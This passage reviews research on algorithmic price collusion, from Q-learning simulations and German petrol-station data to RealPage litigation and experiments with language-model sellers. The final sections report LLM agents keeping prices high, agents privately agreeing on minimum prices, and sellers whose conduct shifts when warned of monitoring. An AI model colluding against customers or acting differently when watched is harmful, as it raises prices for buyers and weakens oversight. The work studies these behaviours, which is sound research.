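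3. Both now earn 2, and the estimate for keeping the money drops quickly.
4. The agents have rarely tried investing in the meantime, so their estimate for it still reflects the time when both invested. They return to investing almost together.

Neither agent invests alone for long enough to learn how low the payoff is. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the cooperative outcome can persist only if the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*), which is about 67% when *g* is 1.8. Below that threshold, whether the agents reach the cooperative outcome depends on their starting estimates. The proof treats learning as a continuous process and assumes that both agents start with identical estimates. If their starting estimates differ, the system can behave chaotically, although the simulated agents spend about as much time cooperating as the formula predicts.

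The problem arises because an agent learns faster about the action it prefers than about the others. Banchio and Mantegazza show that an agent that learns about all its actions at the same speed will find the best action in any game where one action is best whatever its opponents do. This holds for any number of opponents, even if they use different algorithms.

### Profits from prices not charged

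One way to equalise the speeds is to update every estimate in every period. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested this in a simulated market where the cheaper seller takes every customer, each unit costs 2, and the agents choose among 100 prices up to 10. Asynchronous agents updated only their estimate for the price they had charged. Synchronous agents also updated their estimates for every other price, by working out what it would have earned against the rival's actual price. The synchronous agents soon learned to charge close to cost, while the asynchronous ones settled at substantially higher prices.

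In the two-price example, if the agents updated both estimates, the first period would cut the estimate for the high price from 1.40 to 0.70, because a price of 2 earns nothing against a rival charging 0.50. Both agents would then stay at the low price. But a firm can update its estimate for a price it didn't charge only if it knows how many customers it would have won at that price.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, accept the result but attribute it to a different feature of the design, the way the agents explored. Asker and colleagues' agents started with very high estimates for every price and moved on whenever a price did worse than expected, as the agents in the worked example do. They did not explore at random. Calvano and colleagues ran asynchronous agents without memory in a similar market with 15 prices and a unit cost of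 1. With random exploration, nearly all of them ended at about 1.07, the lowest price above cost, but with optimistic starting estimates, prices stayed high.

They then let the agents see the previous period's prices. The randomly exploring agents charged high prices only when their discount factor, the weight they gave future profits, was high enough. The optimistic agents charged high prices even when it was close to zero. An agent that barely values the future has no reason to fear punishment, so the optimistic agents must have been making a mistake. The effect of the discount factor on the randomly exploring agents is the best evidence that their high prices had a different cause.

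### Experiments that coincide

Lambin (2024) argues in *Less than meets the eye* that random exploration misleads agents too. Agents that train together form their first estimates of profit while their rivals are also experimenting. Those estimates can differ greatly from the profits available once the experimenting stops, and slow learning preserves the error. If the agents then reduce their exploration at the same time, they may never find profitable price cuts.

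The market in Calvano and colleagues' original experiments illustrates the first step. Its price grid is centred on 1.70, well above the Nash price of 1.47. The most profitable reply to a rival charging 1.70 is about 1.57, according to the market's demand formula. An agent whose rival is still experimenting therefore has good reason to prefer a price above the Nash level, and it may keep this preference after the rival stops experimenting.

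Lambin reports that agents without memory also reach high prices in that market, which would mean that punishment isn't needed to explain those prices. The 1.07 result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it comes from a different market. Calvano and colleagues ran their memoryless agents with identical products, where a small price cut wins every customer and the profit from undercutting is hard to miss. In the original market, customers move only gradually to the cheaper seller, so an agent can more easily overlook the gain.

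Abada and Lambin (2023) come to a similar view from simulations of firms that operate batteries. They show that seemingly collusive decisions could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated algorithms, and suggest that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the algorithms learn.

Price tests coincide most when the algorithms make no random choices. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method tries the price that could plausibly turn out best, given the limited data it has on each. Two identical copies that see identical results will always test the same price at the same time, so neither can observe what undercutting earns. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, Hansen, Misra and Pai study sellers that run price experiments and ignore their competitors. They find that long-run prices match the Nash equilibrium when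 the results are noisy, but can reach the joint monopoly level when the results are clear.

Noise can also make agents less competitive. Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulate traders who have private information about an asset and use Q-learning to decide how much of it to trade. Large orders are more competitive, but their profits vary more with other people's random orders. Suppose a small order always earns 1, while a large one earns 2.2 or 0.2 with equal chance, or 1.2 on average. If an agent correctly values the large order at 1.2, one bad result lowers its estimate to 0.7 under the halfway updating rule. The agent switches to the small order and, once exploration has ended, never tries the large one again, so the estimate stays too low. An estimate that is too high after a good result doesn't last, because the agent keeps placing large orders and later results correct it.

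Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning bias. If all the traders drop their aggressive orders this way, they trade less and earn more, as a cartel would. The simulations also produce profits that depend on a threat of retaliation, mainly when there is little random trading.

### Whether the punishments deter anything

These mechanisms raise the possibility that the punishments in Calvano and colleagues' experiments are real but do not keep prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined this by training 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market, freezing them and running forced-deviation tests. As in the original study, a one-period price cut usually lost money, in this case in 92% of pairs. They then calculated the most profitable sequence of prices against each frozen partner. It would have raised the agent's profit by 17.5% on average, and in all but one of the pairs at least one agent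 could have earned more.

They also forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its price, typically from about 1.78 to 1.51, much as it did after a price cut. In 914 pairs, the agents returned to the same price or cycle from every possible starting point. A return to high prices after a cut is weak evidence of a punishment scheme if the agents would have returned after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule may legitimately respond to increases as well as cuts, so their strongest evidence is the 17.5%.

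That figure is hard to reconcile with the original finding that the average agent gave up only 0.2% of its profit. Part of the gap may come from how the losses were measured. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the earlier losses as covering one step, while theirs allow for a whole plan of prices. The original researchers also trained agents until their strategies stabilised, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million periods and restarted the market every 10,000. They repeated their checks on only five pairs trained in the original way. Frick, using a newer algorithm, found that where punishment did not sustain high prices, the gain from deviating was typically a few hundredths of a percent. The missed profit therefore appears to depend heavily on the algorithm, how it is trained and how the profit is measured.

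### Learners that reach the competitive price

Some algorithms have mathematical guarantees, usually stated in terms of regret. An algorithm's regret is the profit it would have made by charging the best single price throughout, with the rival's prices held fixed, minus the profit it actually made. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per period shrinks towards zero. The two agents stuck at a price of 2 don't meet this standard. After 1,000 periods each has earned about 1,000, but charging 0.50 throughout against the same rival prices would have earned 1,250, and the shortfall grows by 0.25 every period.

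With more than two prices, two no-regret sellers can still follow a correlated pattern of high prices in which no single fixed price would have earned either of them more. A stricter standard, no swap regret, applies to each price separately. For example, on the occasions when a seller charged 1.80, no other price would have earned it more. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues describe earlier proofs that average prices become competitive if both sellers meet this standard.

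They also prove a similar result for "mean-based" algorithms, which almost never choose a price whose average past performance is clearly worse than another's. This class includes many standard methods. If both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller takes everything, they end up at competitive prices. The proof does not guarantee that this happens soon, because its upper bound on the number of periods grows with *k*^(3*k*), where *k* is the number of prices. For 20 prices, *k*^(3*k*) is more than 10⁷⁸.

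Bichler and colleagues extend the convergence result to markets where customers switch gradually, and to sellers that observe only their own profit at the price they charged. They prove that mean-based algorithms reach the Nash price or one next to it. In their experiments, prices also converged with most other methods, except Q-learning and identical copies of UCB. When UCB competed against a different algorithm, prices soon fell to the Nash level, and identical copies raised prices much less when there were more than three sellers. One method that converged explores at random, as Banchio and Mantegazza's agents do. Both findings can be right, because coupling depends on the payoffs and the exploration rate.

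### A seller that never responds

These guarantees require both sellers to use a suitable algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show what can happen when only one does. Suppose production costs nothing, customers will pay up to 1, and they all buy from the cheaper seller. Seller A uses a no-regret algorithm, while seller B draws a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 each period, regardless of what A does. If A charges *p*, it wins with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. This is highest at *p* = 1/2, so A will learn to charge about 1/2.

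A then earns 1/4 per period. B wins half the time, at an average price of 1/4, and earns 1/8. Customers pay 3/8 on average, compared with almost nothing under competition. B can earn more by choosing its mix of prices more carefully. In numerical tests, the best fixed mix raised the average price to about 0.74, and the two sellers earned roughly equal profits.

B can't threaten A, because B's prices never depend on A's. B also wouldn't benefit for long from undercutting A, because A's algorithm would learn to charge less. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if A has no swap regret and B uses its best fixed mix of prices, neither could gain more than a negligible amount by switching to any other algorithm.

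This complicates proposals to regulate pricing software by its regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) presents one such proposal, by Hartline and colleagues, which *Learning to Charge More* describes as a statistical audit that a regulator could run on the data pricing algorithms collect. Seller A would pass this audit. Seller B would fail, because it could have earned nearly 1/2 per period against A's actual prices by always charging just under 1/2. A regulator could therefore catch this arrangement by auditing every seller, but not by auditing A alone.

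### The dispute over the word "collusion"

Calvano and colleagues, like Harrington, define collusion by the strategies firms use, so by their definition agents that cannot react to past prices cannot collude, however high their prices. This definition separates a stable arrangement from an error. A firm has a reason to replace a program that has overlooked a profitable price cut, and doing so may bring prices down, but it has no such reason if rivals would punish the cut.

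Supporters of the outcome-based definition have other arguments besides the harm to customers. Banchio and Mantegazza count spontaneous coupling as collusion, and argue that an observer could not tell its results from those of a cartel whose members can't fully monitor each other. Chica and colleagues point out that tests for punishment can miss a locked-in price. Under the narrower definition, high prices result from either threats or a failure to optimise. Neither explanation fits the case of the seller that never responds, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition may need to expand.

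Lambin argues that researchers have mistaken high prices and apparent punishments for genuine collusion, and have made misguided policy recommendations as a result. He calls for simpler interventions against high prices. For example, telling agents what other prices would have earned in the same period should help those that never discovered that undercutting pays. Agents whose rivals do retaliate would still have good reason not to undercut, because the information covers only one period's profit.

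## Field data from markets where firms use pricing software

Economists who study real markets usually have only the prices that firms charged, and they often have to infer from those prices which firms use pricing software. In a simulated market, researchers also know the Nash price and can freeze an algorithm to test it.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where a public body collects prices and pricing software became widely available in 2017. Vendors said their programs learned from past prices, sales and costs, and that most customers let them run without human intervention. The researchers had no list of the stations that used the software.

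Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two members of the team, explain how they identified likely adopters. They looked for sudden changes in four features of each station's pricing:

1. how many times a day it changed its price
2. how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
3. how its prices responded to changes in the price of crude oil
4. how its prices responded to local weather

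For each feature, they found the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a change. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were starting to promote the software, which suggests that the method was detecting adoption.

Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software when its business is already improving. The researchers therefore used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted as an instrumental variable, meaning something that makes adoption more likely but should not affect a station's margin in any other way. Headquarters may help pay for new technology, so a station is more likely to adopt when its brand is doing so, whatever is happening locally. If headquarters also changed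 its pricing policy in other ways at the same time, the estimate would wrongly include the effect of those changes.

| Stations compared | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| All adopters | About 15% higher |
| Adopters with no local competitor | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, only some adopt | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, all adopt | Almost 40% higher |

The margin is the gap between the retail price and the wholesale cost, so the percentage change in the price at the pump is much smaller. A station with a margin of 10 cents a litre would make 11.5 cents after a 15% increase and 14 cents after a 40% increase. In a 2020 version of the work, Assad and the same co-authors estimated smaller margin increases of 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software, but the pattern across types of market was the same.

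The increase took about a year to appear. econlife (2020), a blog that covered an early version of the study, reports the researchers' hypothesis that the algorithms needed that time to learn to collude. Calvano and colleagues' simulated agents could need about a century of hourly price changes to do so. If learning explains the delay, the commercial programs must learn much faster than those agents or start with a good deal of training. Prior training is plausible, since vendors say they first train their programs on historical data. But managers could also have taken a year to trust the software and stop overruling it.

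### Why it matters that every local rival adopts

Software can raise a station's margin without weakening competition, for example by predicting demand better and charging more at busy times. But that would also help a station with no competitors, or one whose rival had not adopted the software. Assad and colleagues found no increase in margins in either case, so the most likely explanation for the increase they did find is a change in how the stations respond to each other.

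Clark and Ershov report some direct evidence of such a change. In markets where every station adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut immediately with a cut of their own, but no more likely to respond to an increase. A station that expects rivals to match its cuts at once has little to gain from cutting. Some of this result may come from how the researchers identified adopters, since a faster response to competitors was one of the four signs of adoption they used, but that doesn't explain why the change applied only to cuts.

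The behaviour resembles enforcement but does not pass the holding test. Tran and Yu calculated that a short-sighted seller also follows a price cut part of the way, and nobody forced these stations to deviate. Other explanations could also account for margins rising only when all the stations adopt the software. Two learning programs could both overlook a profitable price cut, as in Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, and this too requires both sellers to use software. The programs could come from the same vendor, or the stations might have used the software to do more efficiently what petrol retailers already did. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes a study of Melbourne from 2007 to 2013, where retailers at first raised prices every Wednesday and later followed a small group of stations that moved first.

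Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software companies or petrol brands in the study.

### Faster software without learning

Prices can also rise when the software neither learns nor punishes. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two of the retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday morning. The fastest retailers responded quickly when slower ones changed their prices. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

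The simulated market from the earlier sections illustrates their explanation. Suppose seller A changes its price once a week, while seller B's software responds almost immediately with whatever price earns B the most at that moment. If A charges the Nash price of 1.473, B does the same and each earns 0.223. If A charges 1.64 instead, B's most profitable response is about 1.55. A earns 0.237 and B earns 0.295, both more than at the Nash price.

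A has no reason to cut its price, because B would quickly follow. B has no reason to change its price, because it already charges the price that earns it the most. This outcome doesn't require threats, memory, or concern for future profit. B, the faster seller, charges less than A, as in the retail data, and also earns more. In Brown and MacKay's model, when sellers differ only in how often they can reprice, prices are between this outcome and the Nash price.

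When the researchers fitted the model to their data, they estimated that the algorithms raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. These figures depend on the model because the researchers did not observe the same retailers without the software. With only five retailers, it is also hard to separate the effect of speed from other differences between them, such as delivery or reputation.

Differences in pricing speed don't explain the German results well, because they should raise prices even when only one station adopts the software. But Brown and MacKay also show that if every seller uses an algorithm that responds to the others' prices, simple rules can support prices as high as a cartel's without any scheme of reward and punishment. They read the German results as a sign of either collusion or this kind of mutual commitment to a pricing rule.

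Badly chosen pricing rules can produce high prices that benefit nobody. Brown and MacKay recall two Amazon sellers of the same book. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million.

More recent field evidence suggests that pricing software can also be associated with lower prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) estimates how hard it is for customers to search for products in different online categories, and compares prices where sellers appear to use algorithms more or less. Prices were lower where algorithm use was heavy and searching was difficult. This fits the paper's model, in which algorithms collude on advertising as well as prices.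 Sellers that stop outbidding each other for advertising spend less, and may pass part of the saving on to customers. However, the researchers inferred algorithm use from how closely a seller's prices followed its competitors', and prices can also move together because sellers face the same costs.

### Rivals that share a vendor

The pricing programs in most simulations have no common controller and affect each other only through the market. When competitors take pricing advice from the same company, that company can coordinate their prices without any program having to learn to collude. Economists call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

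The most prominent alleged example is American landlords' use of RealPage's software. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes how landlords gave RealPage daily, nonpublic information about their leases, including how many tenants had renewed and at what rent. The software used this information to recommend rents to competing landlords. One of them, Willow Bridge, manages more than 240,000 homes and reviewed the recommendations every day. The department alleged that the landlords violated antitrust law in two ways, by sharing sensitive information and by agreeing with RealPage to align their prices using its software.

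If the allegations are true, people designed the system to use competitors' data and landlords signed contracts to take part. That would be strong evidence that software can help firms coordinate, but weak evidence that independent learning agents do so on their own. The distinction is harder to draw in the German petrol market, where, according to Harrington (2024), stations widely adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. Assad and colleagues could not observe which algorithm each station used, so some of the increase in margins may come from competitors sharing a program.

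By late 2026, settlements had ended several of the American cases:

- The federal government settled with RealPage in November 2025. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports the court's approval in May. RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic information to determine rents, and stop training its models on data from active leases.
- In July 2026, the government proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge. It would also ban the company from using outside software that sets minimum rents, or limits reductions, based on competitors' rents.
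- A federal court in Tennessee approved nearly $360 million in settlements between renters and the companies they had sued, as Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, explains that the settling companies deny wrongdoing and that the court did not decide who was right.

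Nine states reached a $7 million settlement with the landlord LivCor in June 2026, but the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7 Million Settlement with Property Management Company LivCor* (2026) describes the lawsuit against RealPage as ongoing. A judge cancelled the March 2027 jury trial in the District of Columbia's separate case, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. The settlements do not establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much.

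*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* lists work by Calder-Wang and Kim on rental housing among the studies that link algorithmic pricing to higher prices or coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim ask in their title whether the software brings efficiency gains or price coordination. The two are hard to tell apart in a housing boom, because a program that only measures demand better will also raise rents when demand is strong. Rents during a downturn are more informative, because that program should then cut them quickly to fill empty homes, while a cartel would try to hold them up.

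### When people choose whether to delegate

In practice people decide whether to adopt a pricing algorithm, but most simulations assume that both sellers use one. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* tested the adoption decision in a laboratory with 300 participants, who played five pricing games in pairs and changed partners between games. In each round, both players chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller if its price was no more than 4. Prices of 0, 1 and 2 were Nash prices.

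The researchers had trained a Q-learning algorithm and frozen its strategy. It charged 4 until someone deviated, then charged 1 until both players had charged 1 in the same round, and then returned to 4. One group of participants set prices themselves. A second group could let the algorithm make all their decisions in a game, and a third could ask for its advice and overrule it. The researchers told the second and third groups how well the algorithm had performed, and everyone practised against it.

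Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the group and the game, and more did so when they could overrule it. In the first game, the option to hand over decisions raised the average market price by 0.64. By the last game, the average price was 3.12 among participants without access to the algorithm, 2.72 among those who could hand over decisions and 2.22 among those who could ask it for advice. Participants without the algorithm had learned to collude, and having it available seems to have hindered collusion in the other groups.

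When both players delegated pricing to the algorithm, the price was always 4. But after the first game, both delegated in only about a quarter of pairs. More often, only one did. In about a third of these mixed pairs, the player who had not delegated repeatedly undercut the algorithm by charging 3, then charged 1 to end the punishment. Followed consistently, this strategy earns 180 in one round and 30 in the next, an average of 105, compared with 120 for cooperating. Players who had delegated averaged 21.1 per round against opponents who did this, and 90.4 in the other mixed pairs. The researchers conclude that these opponents were willing to lose money to do better than the other player. Participants who could overrule the algorithm often did so during punishments by charging more than 1. This prolonged the punishment, which ended only when both players charged 1.

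A manager whose pay depends on profit may be less willing to give up money to beat a rival, so these results may understate how well such an algorithm would work in business. But they fit the German finding that margins did not rise when only some stations adopted pricing software. They also raise a problem for field studies, because firms may abandon software that leaves them open to undercutting, and the markets where every firm still uses it could be the ones where it happened to work well. The instrument in the German study reduces this problem but may not remove it.

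### What price records leave out

Researchers can rarely tell from prices which algorithm a firm uses, or even whether the algorithm learns. Clark and Ershov call for competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software, partly to find out whether the effect on competition comes from rivals using the same program or different ones. A census could also help with the survival test, which requires knowing when a station changed owner or vendor. If the local market kept its high margins after the change, that would suggest an arrangement that did not depend on the original pair of programs.

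Prices also give little evidence of what a firm told its program to maximise. A program that optimises for long-term profit and one with a fixed instruction to match the cheapest competitor could set similar prices for months. The surplus test doesn't apply here, since these firms want as much profit as they can get.

The largest gap in the field data is how a program would respond to a defector. Price cuts usually have a cause, such as a fall in wholesale costs, that also gives competitors a reason to cut. To identify a punishment, researchers need a cut without such a cause, and firms have little incentive to make one. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag any that respond to price cuts with a strategy designed to keep prices high. Regulators would need access to the software. The proposed Willow Bridge settlement would provide some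 access by requiring the company to let the Justice Department inspect the code of the company's own pricing program.

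## Simulated markets with language-model sellers

A firm can set prices with a language model by showing it the firm's recent sales and asking for a price, without first training a program. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested what happens when two competing firms do this. They put prompted agents into the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning, where the Nash price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Many later studies use their design.

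### One model with two prompts

Fish and colleagues used GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. A run lasted 300 periods. In each one, each seller's copy of the model received:

- an instruction to maximise the user's profit in the long run
- the cost of a unit and a ceiling above which no customer would buy
- both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, with its own sales and profits
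- two files of notes, called plans and insights, from the previous period

The model then wrote down its reasoning, rewrote both files and set a price. The researchers did not give it the demand formula, tell it that its rival was a program, or mention coordination. The notes helped GPT-4 find the monopoly price when it was the only seller. It found that price in all 12 runs with its notes and in 6 of 12 without them.

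The opening instruction had one of two endings. With the profit prompt, the model was told to explore different strategies but to avoid "actions which undermine profitability". With the undercutting prompt, it was encouraged to try risky or aggressive experiments and told that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level in the last 50 periods. The average price was 1.69 with the undercutting prompt, which gives a price-based collusion index of about 0.48. Prices were much higher with the profit prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

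The model already knew what the reminder about undercutting said. When the researchers asked fresh copies whether a lower price would usually sell more, all 20 answered yes under each prompt. To test whether the model's notes affected its prices, they rewound finished runs to an early period, replaced the plans with a single sentence and erased the insights. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised the next price by 0.039 on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The erasure alone can't explain changes in opposite directions, so the notes do influence the price. But these effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the Nash and monopoly prices, and only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the plans mentioned price wars. Fear of a price war therefore seems to explain a modest part of the high prices. The agents also followed each other's price changes, but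 by less than even a short-sighted seller would, so it is unclear whether they enforced the high prices.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79, which gives a price index of about 0.70, but the profit index was only 0.43. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 throughout would have had a profit index of about 0.89, so prices must have varied considerably between runs, between sellers or over time.

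### Patient and short-sighted sellers

When Fish and colleagues added a line to the undercutting prompt saying that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, the average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and references to price wars became more common in the model's plans. In theory, sellers that care little about future profit should not be able to sustain high prices.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that patience had a large effect on prices when they stated the discount factor as a number. They gave agents running an open-weight DeepSeek model a discount factor of either 0.95 (patient) or 0 (short-sighted) and ran each pairing ten times. Two patient agents settled at an average price of $1.80, a patient and a short-sighted agent at $1.62, and two short-sighted agents at $1.47, the Nash price.

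The mixed pair's price is still 10% above the Nash level of 1.47, but this may not require cooperation. In one run that the researchers describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60. As in Brown and MacKay's model of fast and slow retailers, a seller that considers only its immediate profit will charge more than 1.47 if its rival does.

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion breaks up as more sellers join. They found prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they measured all three against the two-seller Nash price, and the Nash price falls as sellers are added. Their demand formula gives a different benchmark for each market:

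| Patient sellers | Average price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.73 |
| Three | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Four | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| Five | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Sellers in the three-seller market charged the full monopoly price, and the lowest price in the five-seller market was still about 15% above the Nash price for five sellers. Prices in the five-seller market had not settled after 1,000 periods, so they might have fallen further. Adding sellers beyond the third seems to weaken collusion, but by less than the published percentages suggest.

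### Different models in the same market

Competing firms may well buy software built on different models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in the same kind of market, using the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek with reasoning off or at its minimum. The agents received a shortened version of the profit prompt, 20 periods of history and brief notes. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with 200 periods per run. The Nash price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

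| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Runs ending near Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 0 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 10 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 5 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 10 |

The index for GPT is negative because in most runs its agents' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because the agents competed. Something similar happened in four of the Gemini runs, where the price stayed at 3.00, the opening price of every Gemini agent in the study. Each seller in those four runs earned less than half of what it would have earned at the Nash price, yet the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.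 A price-based index would count these runs as extreme collusion, though they left both customers and sellers worse off.

Gemini was the price leader and opened higher than the other models. Markets that paired it with Claude or DeepSeek settled at higher profits than the average of the two single-model markets. But DeepSeek consistently earned more than its partners in the two-model markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. When two Gemini agents shared a market with two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek seller extra profit equal to 28% of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit. In markets with one agent of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

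Lee compares this to price leadership among human firms, where one firm keeps its price high and others profit by charging slightly less. A regulator looking for the firm that raised the price would find one that gained relatively little. Gemini's opening price was also the same whichever models it faced, which suggests that the price reflects an individual tendency.

Mixing different models did not reliably lower prices. The mixed markets had an average profit index of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. The effects of particular combinations are also uncertain, because none remained statistically significant in Lee's main test after correction for the number of comparisons. The evidence that mixing reduces collusion is strongest for the market with one of each model. Whether prices settled depended more clearly on which models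 took part. They settled in 102 of 120 runs without GPT but in only 11 of 100 runs with it.

### What the model can see

*How language model agents reshape price competition* shows that the same models can price high or competitively depending on how a firm uses them. The main experiments used a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer and the Nash price is close to cost. In one arrangement, modelled on Fish and colleagues' design, the model set a single price every period after receiving the full record of past prices, including its rival's. In the other, it received only a summary of how its own prices had performed. Every 25 or 50 periods it assigned a probability to each possible price, and the program drew prices from that distribution until the next update. The second arrangement is cheaper because the firm calls the model less often.

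Two sellers using the first arrangement kept prices high. Two using the second soon fell to near the lowest prices available.

The arrangements differ in several ways, so the researchers changed one feature at a time in the market where customers switch gradually. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full record with a summary, had the largest effects. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain. When agents saw full records and rival prices, at least 96% of their notes discussed the rival, compared with at most 6% when they saw summaries and no rival prices.

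Keppo and colleagues found similar evidence. The average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58 when one of their sellers could not see the other's past prices. Q-learning agents, by contrast, can reach high prices with no record of their rival, because they fail to discover that undercutting is profitable. The language models' high prices seem to depend more on seeing the other seller's prices, perhaps because the model reasons about how the rival will respond or because a visible price is easy to copy.

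A firm could have good reasons to choose the more competitive arrangement. With it, the language model earned 71 to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods against four standard learning algorithms, mainly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. The high-price arrangement could be exploited. One algorithm that used its rival's visible prices priced a step or two below them and took 71% of the profit, until the language model stopped pricing high and both sellers' prices fell.

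### Prompts written by another model

Firms can also have software improve their prompts. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) let two sellers compete in several simulated markets, then gave the complete records to another language model and asked it to improve the strategic advice that both sellers received. The process ran for three rounds. Tian told the optimising model to keep the advice general and not to use the prompt to pass secret information.

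The sellers were already charging supracompetitive prices before optimisation, and optimisation did not significantly change their total profit. But their prices became steadier, and each firm's profit moved closer to its share under a monopoly. The advice was to keep a stable price difference between the products and avoid ties. It also worked in markets that were not used in the optimisation.

These results are weaker evidence about independent sellers than the paper's title suggests, because one optimiser saw both firms' private records and wrote the same advice for both, much as a shared software vendor could. A closer test of independent learning would give each firm its own optimiser with access only to that firm's records.

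### Sellers that can exchange messages

Sellers that can talk to each other can raise prices more directly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game among three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

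When the agents couldn't message each other directly, they used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is much weaker. Sellers of identical goods also charge the same price under perfect competition, and Anthropic doesn't report how far these prices were above cost. The same article gives another possible reason for the matching, that copies of one model tend to make the same choice. In a different game, copies that could communicate all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

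Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, compared markets with and without messages. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80, and five buyers valued it at $100. Each participant could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds, and matched participants traded at the midpoint of their offers. GPT-4.1 played the sellers in the experiments below, and the first two conditions had ten sessions each.

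| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with a warning about monitoring | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could exchange messages asked for higher prices, and their asking prices became more alike. Without messages, the average asking price was no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds. But there is no sign that communication raised sellers' profits. The profit estimates are imprecise, and the averages imply that sellers with messages completed only about 43 trades per session, compared with about 79 without, apparently because they asked for more than the buyers would pay.

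Because there are equal numbers of buyers and sellers, all ten could trade at any price from the sellers' valuation of $80 to the buyers' valuation of $100. Agrawal and colleagues treat the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price, but a price of $96 may only show that the sellers bargained hard rather than colluded.

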